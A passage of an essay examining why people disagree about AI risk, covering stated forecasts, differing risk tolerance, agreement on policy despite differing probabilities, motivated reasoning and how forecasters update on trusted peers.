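A more basic objection is that "hidden assumption" is often the wrong description. Blake and Yael each wrote down a probability and their reasons for it, so nobody had to uncover anything. They still disagreed because the future of AI is very hard to predict. A critic can always attribute the difference to a deeper assumption, but if every disagreement counts as evidence of one, no result could count against the theory.

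Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* makes the best case for looking for hidden assumptions. It argues that disputes which seem to be about values often rest on unstated beliefs about facts. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen guessed that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to America's annual growth. Two months later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15 percent chance that by 2030 there would be an AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures all of the sun's energy. People with such different expectations will find each other's policies baffling, and it helps to know why. But Cowen and Christiano both stated their expectations openly, and comparing their forecasts shows where they disagree without showing who is right.

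Other disputes are about how much risk to accept. Suppose two people agree that a new model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that a year's delay would prevent it. One thinks the disaster would be 50 times as bad as the delay, and the other thinks it would be 200 times as bad. The expected harm from releasing the model now is then half the harm of the delay for the first person, who would release it, and twice the harm of the delay for the second, who would wait. They could still disagree about the release after publishing all their assumptions.

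People can also disagree about the probability of catastrophe and still agree on policy. One of the 2023 sceptics thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high. Two people who share that view could skip the argument about probability and discuss the policies.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, divides the premises in these debates into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The division is useful because different kinds of disagreement need different remedies. In the Munk debate, a definition would have cleared up part of the disagreement about "existential threat", but it would not help two people who disagree about whether extinction matters more than present injustice.

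Interests are harder to deal with, because a person who benefits from a conclusion can replace any assumption that fails. Someone whose company would lose money under a new law might first argue that AI isn't dangerous, then that the danger is far off, and then that only his company can handle it. If the assumptions keep changing but the conclusion doesn't, they probably weren't the reason for it. Anthropic's answers to LayerX and OX Security raised a similar suspicion.

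Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds, and for the concerned group it was whether leading alignment researchers would. This could be simple conformity within each group, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence.
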